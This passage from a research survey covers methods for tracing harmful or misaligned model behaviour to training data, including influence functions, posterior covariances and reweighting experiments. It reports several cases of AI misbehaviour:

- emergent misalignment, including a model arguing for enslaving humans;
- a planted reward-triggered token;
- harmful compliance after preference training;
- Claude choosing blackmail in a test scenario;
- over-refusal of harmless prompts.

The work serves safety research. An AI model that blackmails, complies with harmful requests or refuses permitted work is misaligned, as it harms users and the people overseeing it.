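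In a full pretraining run, the derivative can become useless. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters on web text and arithmetic. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step they worked backwards. Over 30,518 steps, this multiplies it by more than 10^52, and almost 45% of the influence scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size prevented the overflow, but in two runs the predictions still had rank correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with the results of retraining. The method worked well on four 100-step stretches of training in a 152-million-parameter model, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99.

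A derivative this large means that tiny changes to the data can substantially change the result of training, so the exact slope is a poor guide to the effect of a change of normal size. Averaging over many networks, as the posterior does, might smooth out these fluctuations, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

Their results are more encouraging for audits of whole sources. When they changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the ranking of individual blocks of text was almost unrelated to the original ranking, with correlations no higher than 0.09, but patterns across the four kinds of arithmetic text carried over. Removing the kinds that most often had extreme scores, whether helpful or harmful, did the most damage. When they removed worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Ranking the four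 kinds by how often they had extreme scores gave the same order as ranking them by damage, but this would happen by chance one time in 24.

### Designing a retraining test

Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. One is the squared gap between the prediction and the average result of retraining. The other is the variance between runs on the same data, which no attribution method can reduce if the new run uses a different seed.

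The usual test is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores across models retrained on random subsets of the data. A mixture audit can use random mixtures near the current one instead of random subsets.

A method can get a perfect rank correlation even if its predictions are ten times too large. An auditor who claims a particular effect size should also plot the measured changes against the predicted ones and check that the slope is close to one. Noise lowers the correlation. If scores vary as much between seeds as between mixtures, even perfect predictions correlate at only about 0.71 with single runs. Averaging four seeds per mixture raises this to 0.89. Similarly, Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that tests that remove a single example can fail because the effect is tiny compared with the noise.

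Random mixtures rarely point in the worst direction, so the test should also include the mixture that the audit identifies as most damaging. The auditor should record the prediction before training, as *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) did for instruction-tuning mixtures with three seeds each. In eight comparisons between a uniform mixture and one chosen for each task, a linear fit predicted that the chosen mixture would do worse every time, and a quadratic fit predicted this seven times. The chosen mixture did better in six, by up to 13.8 percentage points. Adding second-order terms therefore doesn't guarantee that a prediction will hold far from the data.

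The auditor should also choose the behaviour score in advance, because safety measures can disagree about the same model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems and found that it became less harmful on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another. Pretraining data can produce similar disagreements. *MixtureVitae* (2025) compared models trained in the same way on four data sets. The model trained on Common Corpus complied with 71% of harmful requests on one benchmark, the lowest rate of the four, but had the worst result on a test of toxic output.

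### How many training runs a test needs

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number of runs is

runs per mixture ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

Here Δ is the predicted effect and σ is the standard deviation of the measured score between runs on the same mixture. Suppose the derivative predicts that moving five percentage points of the data to forum text will raise flattery from 40% to 42.5%, and that the true flattery rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. If the auditor judges 500 replies from each model, sampling adds at most 2.2 points of noise, so σ is about 3.0. With a small-sample correction, the test needs 24 runs on each mixture.

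Judging 5,000 replies from each model lowers σ to 2.1 and the number of runs needed to 13 per mixture, or 26 in total. At the price of the large Olmo 3 model, these would still cost about $72 million. Doubling the shift would reduce the number to about five per mixture if the response is linear, but a larger shift makes curvature more likely. Measuring the effect to within one point either way, instead of only detecting it, would take about 35 runs per mixture.

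Even a well-designed study can have too few seeds. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) used 12 matched seeds to compare a fixed mixture with three methods that adjust the mixture during reinforcement learning. The methods' average gains were between 0.16 and 0.61 points, and every 95% interval included zero. The widths of the intervals imply that the differences had a standard deviation of about 1 point. At that level, 12 seeds can reliably detect an effect of about 0.9 points, but detecting 0.6 points would take about 24 seeds. These runs started from the same pretrained model, so pretraining from scratch could add more variation.

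### Fitting a regression to small training runs

The main alternative to the derivative is to train many small models on different mixtures and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the shares. This method measures the effect of finite shifts in real training runs, including the effect of when training stops, and doesn't need a posterior. RegMix, the best-known version, used 512 models with a million parameters each. *RegMix-D* (2026) extends it by using the losses recorded during training, and with only 128 models it did better than RegMix.

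In *Olmix*, which Ai2 used to develop Olmo 3, Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) training runs for m sources, or 18 runs for five sources. They trained models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, 18 such runs take less than 2% of the computation for training one 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as models with a billion did, with correlations of about 0.89 or more, but the correlation was only 0.73 for models with one million parameters.

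The recommended log-linear law needs few runs because it allows only certain interactions. Its fitted loss for a blend can never be higher than the average for the blend's parts, so it can't represent the 12 harmful interactions that Mao and Du found. Their full model can represent them, but it needs 153 terms for 17 sources. On 64 mixtures used to train 1-billion-parameter models, a simplified version of their model ranked the results with a correlation of 0.975, compared with 0.879 for a fit without interactions. In simulations based on their fitted model, choosing the mixtures carefully instead of at random reduced the number of runs needed by about a quarter.

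It is simple to test the regression on held-out mixtures. *GEM* (2026), for example, trained 256 small models, fitted the regression to 205 of them and tested it on the other 51. This shows how well the regression works for other small models, but not whether it works for a large one. A small data source may never repeat in a short training run but repeat many times in a long one, and *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that this difference is why mixture experiments fail to scale.

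Searching for the extreme point of a fitted formula tends to lead to places where the formula is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that the mixture with the best predicted loss did not perform best when they trained larger models. They got better results by adding a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions of the data. An auditor who searches for the most damaging mixture could likewise report a worst case that appears only because of an error in the fit.

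These regressions mostly predict losses and capability scores. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's in-house system for predicting scores on groups of capabilities. *CausalMix* (2026) trained 512 small models on fine-tuning mixtures that include a category of safety and refusal examples, but this category is an input, and safety behavior may not be among the predicted outcomes. No published regression appears to predict refusal, sycophancy or deception from the proportions of data in a pretraining mixture.

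*K2-Horizon* (2026) is the closest case, and it gives reason for caution. It used models' losses to predict scores on 13 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The regression predicted that, of three candidate mixtures, the one with the most fine-tuning data would be worst on 11 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. But that mixture had the highest average score in longer training runs with 1.5-billion-parameter models.

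An auditor using regression also can't find an influential group of documents inside a source without separating that group before training, but can use the covariance to score each document afterwards. Auditors can combine the two approaches. *FastMix* (2026) describes IDEAL, a method that uses influence functions to estimate each source's contribution and rebalance the mixture. An auditor could also compare the approaches on small models that already show the behaviour. The slope of the fitted formula at the current mixture should match the derivative from the covariance. If the two clearly differ, at least one is wrong, and the auditor would learn this before anyone pays for a large training run.

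## Tests of posterior covariances on neural networks

A full test of the audit would use a posterior covariance to predict how a change in pretraining data affects a behaviour, then retrain the language model to check. Published experiments have tested parts of this. The closest either change pretraining text and measure something inside the network, or change other data and measure something closer to behaviour.

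### Responses inside a small language model

Baker and colleagues estimated how each of the 16 attention heads in their two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer would respond if the training data shifted towards one part of the Pile. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Each head's score was the rise in the loss when only that head's weights varied.

Baker and colleagues estimated each head's response to thousands of individual tokens and looked for patterns that explained most of the variation. One pattern, which broadly followed where words begin and end, explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and it was nearly the same for every head. The next pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the model's induction circuit from the other eleven. This circuit continues repeated text, so if "the cat"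 appeared earlier, it predicts "cat" after a later "the". Earlier work had identified the same heads by other methods, and the separation appeared in all four training runs they examined.

The covariances therefore contain information about how a network uses its data, but most of the signal was common to all the heads. Scores for different behaviours might also share a dominant response. If so, an auditor would need precise estimates to find which training data drives flattery in particular.

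Baker and colleagues did not retrain the model on a shifted mixture, so their results can't show whether the heads would have responded as predicted.

### Predicting the losses of retrained networks

Kreer and colleagues compared their estimates with results from retrained networks, using the loss on individual test examples as the behaviour score. They measured success with the linear datamodeling score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

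The first test used an image classifier with 1.97 million parameters and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The researchers estimated how much training images influenced the loss on each of 10,000 test images, then trained 100 new networks on random subsets of the training images. Sampling predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better when the subsets were small and slightly worse when they were large.

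When Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with five different seeds, the scores varied substantially, although the methods agreed with one another within each repeat. They suggest that either the score is unreliable or influence estimates in general do not capture the effect of retraining. Their design may have contributed to the problem, because they trained the original network for eight passes through the data and the new ones for only one.

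In the second test, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Pythia-14M, 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, and predicted its loss on 256 other passages. Sampling scored 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. For now, this test gives an auditor no evidence that sampling beats a simple comparison of gradients. Classical methods also have trouble with language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a paper on editing influential training examples, cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of reweighting or filtering data.

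Even a high score would not have shown that a method can identify which of several mixtures raises a particular behaviour the most, which is what an auditor needs to know. Kreer and colleagues' formula computes the correlation across test examples for each retrained model, so it measures how well a method predicts which passages will be hard for a given model. A method could do that well and still be bad at comparing mixtures.

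For the much larger Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues inspected examples instead of retraining. The estimates linked words to their translations, such as "She" and the French "elle", and numerals to their spellings. These links are plausible, but they don't show what would happen if the data changed.

### Choosing data to change a network

A more demanding test is to choose a change in the data from the sensitivities, make the change and see whether the network responds as intended. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each score and a column for each training example. A small change dq in the data changes the average scores by dμ = nβχ dq. To produce a desired change dμ, they invert this relation:

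dq = (1/nβ) χ† dμ

Here χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. This change has the smallest sum of squares of all the changes to the data that would produce dμ to first order. With only one score, it changes each example in proportion to its centred sensitivity, which is also the direction of the most damaging mixture under a root-mean-square limit. Tests of this method therefore also indirectly test the search for the most damaging mixture.

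Wang and Murfet first tried to strengthen or suppress the induction circuit in the same 3-million-parameter transformer. They used the second pattern in the responses to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit. They then multiplied those tokens' weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models at each setting. Induction heads almost never formed when the weight was zero. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made them form earlier and become stronger. Models trained with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with quadrupled weights often had three.

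Wang and Murfet changed a language model's pretraining data and checked the result by training from scratch, so their experiment is the closest match to the audit on the data side. But models learn the circuit from repeated text, and most of the selected tokens came from repeated text, so removing those tokens unsurprisingly stopped the circuit from forming. Wang and Murfet did not compare their method with simply reweighting every repeated pair of tokens. Estimating the sensitivities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

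Their second experiment tests movement between modes. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correct or incorrect. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest properly. A network could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. The omitted strings reveal which rule it learned, because only a network that counts brackets would accept them.

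When two modes fit the data equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient λ. For each rule, Wang and Murfet took three networks that followed it or came close, and estimated how 1,024 training strings would change each group's λ. They examined the strings whose estimated effects differed most between the groups, described what those strings had in common and generated thousands more like them. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. In "almost equal" strings, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two.

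They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Predicted effect | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested strings | Fewer networks check nesting | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal strings | More networks check nesting | 49.7% |

Both predictions were right about the direction, but only one was right for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet expected the almost-equal strings to raise λ for networks that count. But when they measured λ on 15 existing networks, it had fallen for all of them, and had fallen most for those that check nesting. They suggest the change may have been too large for a linear approximation. To make room for the new strings, they had removed about a third of the original training set, compared with 18% in the other case.

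The experiment shows that estimates from two modes can help predict which one training will favour. But Wang and Murfet started with networks from both modes. An auditor with a single language model might not know that a second mode exists.

### Reweighting the data of a reward model

The largest test, published in September 2026, used a reward model. Wang and colleagues started from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open model from Google, and trained it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply in each pair labelled as better. If the model scores the better reply r₁ and the worse one r₂, the loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ turns the difference into a probability. They analysed 74,508 pairs, after excluding those whose two texts had become identical when truncated.

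The trained model strongly preferred long, formatted replies. On the RM-Bench benchmark, it chose correctly in 87.6% of the easy comparisons. In the hard ones, where the worse reply is more elaborate, it chose correctly in only 42.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

To correct this, the researchers drew 400 networks from the localised posterior and computed the covariance between the loss on each training pair and the average loss on each kind of comparison. They aimed for a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower loss on hard ones, and used the pseudo-inverse to convert this target into a weight for each pair. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the labels so that training favoured the reply originally labelled worse. They then trained new reward models on the reweighted data with five seeds.

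| Category | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 65.5% | 29.9% | 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 73.2% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 77.3% | 21.4% | 35.2% |
| Requests to refuse | 99.1% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| Requests to answer | 96.3% | 52.2% | 74.9% | 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% | 73.6% | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The overall gain on hard comparisons was 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Chat improved most, and code barely changed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts, fell by 1.4 points. Neither benchmark is a fully independent test, because the target and the main result both came from RM-Bench, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and the strength of the reweighting.

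The method might work simply by penalising long replies. Its weights tended to be lower when the better reply was longer, but the correlation was only −0.23. Wang and colleagues also tried reweighting by length alone. In a single run, this raised hard accuracy by 30 points but cut easy accuracy by 41 and RewardBench 2 accuracy by 9.4. They matched its scale to their own weights instead of tuning it, so a gentler version might have done better.

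The tests did not include a reweighting based on gradient similarity, which would have been a useful comparison. With γ/nβ at about 167, the penalty may have dominated the loss. If it did, the covariance reduces to a comparison of gradients, which takes much less computation.

### Tracing the damage to refusals

The worst side effect was a fall of 44.1 points on harmless requests that only sound alarming, such as asking how to kill an enemy in a video game. Easy comparisons of this kind pair a long, helpful answer with a short refusal.

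Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs with the same form. They searched the replies for typical refusal phrases, grouped the pairs by which reply was a refusal, and compared the average weights:

| Which reply is a refusal | Length of the better reply | Pairs | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Any | 68,510 | 0.99 |
| Only the better one | Any | 2,384 | 0.96 |
| Both | Any | 148 | 0.88 |
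| Only the worse one | No longer than the refusal | 767 | 1.07 |
| Only the worse one | Up to twice as long | 587 | 0.67 |
| Only the worse one | More than twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 |

The 2,112 pairs in the last row make up 2.8% of the data. For 27% of them the weight was negative, so training rewarded the refusal over the answer. Pairs with a similar difference in length, but whose worse reply was not a refusal, had an average weight of 0.56, so length accounts for about 60% of the drop in average weight and the rest was specific to refusals.

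Resetting these pairs' weights to 1 and training five more models cut the loss of accuracy to 13.3 points. The gain on hard comparisons rose from 14.2 to 14.6 points and the drop on RewardBench 2 was unchanged, so the correction for style did not depend on suppressing these pairs.

This is good evidence that a small, recognisable class of data affected how the model judged refusals. It would be stronger if the researchers had also reset an equally large group of other down-weighted pairs, to show how much accuracy would have returned anyway. Wang and colleagues also started with damage from their own reweighting and used the weights, along with a sensible guess about length, to find the cause, whereas an auditor would start with a refusal score and rank the data by its covariance with that score.

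The results also show why an auditor should compare the pairs within each source. Of the 2,112 pairs, 1,956 came from WildGuard, one of seven collections in the training data. WildGuard had the lowest average weight of the seven, 0.64, but its pairs about harmful requests averaged 0.96 and its pairs about harmless ones averaged 0.43. An auditor who saw only the overall average might have blamed the whole collection, including the pairs that train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

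### A finer target

The second target used 15 scores instead of three and specified the same kind of correction in every category. It avoided most of the damage to harmless requests, and the 2,112 pairs received about the same weights as the rest of the data.

The finer target gained less on hard comparisons, lost more on RewardBench 2, and cut easy accuracy in mathematics by 17.2 points. It also changed the data more drastically, swapping the labels of 18% of the pairs. An auditor who adds a score for every known side effect can therefore still cause damage that none of those scores measures.

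### Using the weights on other models

Wang and colleagues reused the weights from the 9-billion-parameter model to train three other reward models, without estimating new sensitivities. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Hard comparisons, 3 scores | RewardBench 2, 3 scores | Hard comparisons, 15 scores | RewardBench 2, 15 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
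| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 | −1.4 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

The weights worked well within the Gemma 2 family. If this also held for pretraining, an auditor could estimate sensitivities on a small model and apply them to a larger one of the same design. Most of the benefit disappeared in Llama. With the 15-score target, Llama's RewardBench 2 score fell as much as Gemma 2's, but Llama gained only 1.9 points on hard comparisons. The sensitivities therefore depend on the model as well as the data, and auditors may learn little about one developer's model by auditing another's.

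Transfer would also save computation. Estimating the sensitivities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target required another training run. The researchers measured the loss on every training pair at every draw, but an audit of whole sources could reduce the computation by using a sample of documents from each.

### A direction but not a size

The reweighting was too large for the linear theory to guarantee its effect, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. To first order, meeting their three-score target meant raising the easy loss by about 2 and lowering the hard loss by about 2. A model that gives both replies the same score has a loss of only 0.69, and no loss can fall below zero. The weights had a standard deviation of 0.56 around an average near 1, so many pairs counted about 50% more or 50% less than before.

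They therefore use the covariance only to choose the direction of the change and find its strength by trial. The experiment showed that the direction still worked at this strength, which is encouraging for an auditor who wants to rank data by its effect. But this is not evidence that the covariance can predict the size of the effect. Testing that would require comparing the predicted and measured changes in loss over a series of much smaller reweightings.

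### The gap between this study and a pretraining audit

A preference pair directly labels one of two replies as better, while a web page affects refusals only through what the model learns from predicting its text, so the link between data and behaviour is probably weaker and harder to detect in pretraining. A reward model's preferences also affect an assistant's behaviour only if the reward model is used to train it. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant with theirs, so the study can't show whether users would have met more refusals.

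All the sensitivities came from one trained checkpoint. The retrained Gemma 2 9B models also started from the same instruction-tuned weights as the original, so they were more likely to end in the same region of weight space than models pretrained from scratch would be.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a posterior covariance on sycophancy or deception, or on how the proportions of a pretraining mixture affect a behaviour score. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy to be a harder target than style. RM-Bench can include versions of a correct answer that differ in length but not in substance, but a flattering answer often makes different claims from a candid one, and agreeing with the user is sometimes correct.

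## What other attribution methods and pretraining experiments have found

Researchers have tested other attribution methods on harmful behaviour more often than they have tested posterior covariances, but nearly always with fine-tuning data. To study pretraining data, they have mostly trained a new model on each data mixture instead of using attribution.

### Tracing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In one case, a model fine-tuned on insecure code began to argue for enslaving humans. Fine-tuning takes little computation, so researchers can remove the suspect examples, train again and see whether the behaviour changes.

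Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They repeated this with wrong advice about cars and education. They then sampled ten replies to each of 44 questions, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 9. After training on the career advice, about 45% of replies scored below 3, the paper's threshold for misalignment.

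The judge's score for a single reply lacks the useful gradient that an influence function needs, but the average score over randomly sampled replies has one, because changing the weights makes some replies more probable:

∇(average score) = average over replies of (s − s̄) · ∇ log p(reply)

Here, s is the reply's score and s̄ is the average score of replies to the same question. This formula is standard in reinforcement learning, and Paulo and colleagues use a version of it. It allows a classical influence function to target a judged refusal rate, provided the auditor samples enough replies.

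Researchers ranked the training examples by their EK-FAC influence, removed a fifth of them, and trained 12 new models for each choice of which fifth to remove. They also tried WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

| Career advice removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
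| The least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. A simple comparison of gradients did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so EK-FAC's curvature correction added little.

Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate by only five percentage points, probably because the remaining examples taught much the same thing. Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The choice of that 5% mattered much more than the amount of data, with rates ranging from about 20% to 60%. Part of the difference came from how well the models learned to give bad advice within the original domain. Models trained on the least influential fifth did so slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full data.

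The rankings also depended on the model. Influence scores from two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for the other two subjects. Scores from another model could still guide the filtering, but less well than the model's own.

### Using an internal direction as the score

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judged score with the projection of the model's activations on a direction v representing a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. The full method still uses gradients and EK-FAC, but the paper also derives versions that need less compute. If we replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignore how the weights connect the activations on different texts, the influence of a training example reduces to v · ∇ₐℓ, where a is the activations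 and ℓ is the loss on the example. This measures how strongly training on the example would push the activations along v.

Projection Difference approximates that push by comparing the activations on the example's reply with those on a reply the model generates. Vector Filter measures only how far the example's activations lie along v, without using a generated reply for comparison. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter.

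Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four data sets (misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes), each mixed half and half with benign examples. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining weakened the trait in every setting. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced "evil" in Qwen the most on all four data sets, and the methods that need less compute often matched ordinary influence functions. The results for sycophancy were broadly similar.

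Gradient-based and direction-based methods can therefore both clean up these data sets, although they may remove different examples. The task was also fairly easy because half of each data set was bad by design, whereas a pretraining mixture doesn't divide so cleanly into good and bad examples. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and changed the misalignment rate about as much as EK-FAC did.

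FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence* also describes a test on OASST1, a set of real conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the full dataset raised an instruction-following score from 38% to 67% but slightly increased harmful output. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same capability with a much lower "evil" score.

### Tracing compliance to preference data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied an unintended fault in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. After preference training, the model complied with harmful requests it had previously refused, but only if the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

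They collected 150 requests of this kind and averaged the difference between the activations on the compliant reply and on the refusal. They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected replies matched this direction. In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused it.

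Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the preference training cut harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead cut them by 78%, but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Twenty language models had written the replies in the data, and removing those from the worst four models cut harmful replies by 84%. An auditor may therefore get a large improvement by removing whole sources, even when the evidence comes from individual examples.

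Scoring the data with the direction cost about $30, not counting the cost of finding the direction, compared with about $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a judge model. The direction gave the largest reduction overall, but the other two methods did better when Xiao and Aranguri removed only a few pairs.

These methods start from a known fault. But Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, describes a pipeline that also found changes nobody had thought to test for. For instance, preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. An auditor who decided in advance which behaviours to score would miss a change like this.

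### Learning from the model's own replies

In reinforcement learning, the model's own replies become its training data, which makes attribution harder. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested this by planting a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After a short round of fine-tuning, early replies to prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" could earn extra reward if they included "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded replies and retraining made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing random replies had no effect. The behaviour therefore had a cause in the training data that an attribution method could find.

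Gradient methods picked out the rewarded replies more than four times as often as chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did at least as well on two of three seeds. The training algorithm compares replies within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every reply earns the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ within groups and so produced large gradients, which means the methods had mostly found the training steps in which the model learned anything.

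Looking at individual replies didn't solve the problem. At the checkpoint Nautiyal studied, most of the model's replies already contained the planted word, so any method that favoured typical replies appeared to work. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the main gradient method ranked a reply with the word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time on the three seeds, where 50% is chance. On a fresh set of replies from the second seed's model, the 62% fell to 53%.

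A posterior covariance could mislead in a similar way, because it is large when the loss on a source varies a lot between networks. An auditor should therefore also rank the sources by that variation alone and check that the covariance predicts retraining results better than this ranking does. Repeating the estimate with new chains would show how stable the covariance ranking is.

Nautiyal chose a concentrated cause so that there would be something to find, but real behaviours may not have such a cause. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy was spread so widely through preference data that filtering it out meant removing much of the data.

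### From a behaviour to web documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the pretraining text behind emergent misalignment. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many features, to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. When they added one of these features to the activations of Gemma 3 27B, as many as 62% of its replies were misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

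They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated such features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. But fine-tuning on tidied versions of the human-written documents produced at most 4.6% misaligned replies, and a third of the replies from the model with that rate were incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote based on the same documents produced up to 10.4% misaligned replies, with few incoherent ones. With the same model and learning rate, pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% misaligned replies.

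Both the content and the form of the text therefore seem to matter. Vetter and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining without the retrieved documents, so their experiment doesn't show that those documents created the features. They also used an open collection of web text, because the models' actual pretraining data are not public. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions for several traits already existed after 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining and could still steer the model after post-training. If directions form that early, a few rare documents are unlikely to be their only source.

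Anthropic considered three explanations for why Claude 4 chose blackmail in a test scenario, and now mainly blames gaps in safety training, which left Claude to fall back on tendencies from pretraining. The company also blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Later versions of Claude stopped choosing blackmail after Anthropic changed its training process. This shows that training can remove the behaviour, but not that the internet text caused it. Testing that would require changing the text and pretraining again.

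### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment of this kind on a smaller model. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and changed only the text about AI. The test questions described situations involving deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and other risks, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before post-training:

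| Pretraining data | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of helpful text did more than a filter that flagged 9.3% of the documents. The researchers had written the added documents around one set of questions, but the effect was almost as large on questions outside that set. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

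The researchers trained only one model on each mixture. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or about $40,000 at $2 an hour. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the 36-point gap, but they could explain the six-point rise from the text about misaligned AI.

Adding 500 million tokens of aligned text at the very end of pretraining led to 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training. Spreading roughly ten times as much throughout pretraining led to 13.2%, a small improvement given how much more text it used.

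### Adding reflections to ordinary documents

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments made up 0.55% of the tokens. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the comments reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points after fine-tuning. Leaving out the most harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, brought no such improvement.

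In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the same comments reduced risky choices by only about 2 points. A regression fitted to small training runs would have badly underestimated the effect in the larger model.

The reduction in risky choices also depended on fine-tuning with replies in the same style as the comments, and was mostly absent with ordinary replies. For resistance to jailbreaks, however, adding the comments only near the end of pretraining worked at least as well as adding them throughout.

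*Safety Pretraining* (2025) made a larger change, using a synthetic safety data set of 300 billion tokens. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested the resulting model, SafeLM, and found that it gave in to fewer attacks than that paper's own small models but refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. Fine-tuning SafeLM's base model on the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* data instead lowered that rate to 17.3%, but the model gave in to more attacks.

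*Alignment Pretraining* cites earlier work in which filtering hazardous technical knowledge out of the training data left models ignorant of the chosen topics. This can make a model safer without making it refuse more often, so a refusal score could fail to measure the benefit at all.

### The last text before post-training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran the pretraining experiment closest to an audit of refusal. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source, such as web text, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same post-training.

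After supervised fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests at almost the same rate. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Mathematics and a second kind of web text did not reduce these losses.

Lu and colleagues also trained on safety text and web text in both orders. Averaged over three benchmarks, preference training lowered the refusal rate by 20.9 points when the safety text came last and by 35.9 when it came first. A posterior that treats the data as an unordered set would predict no difference.

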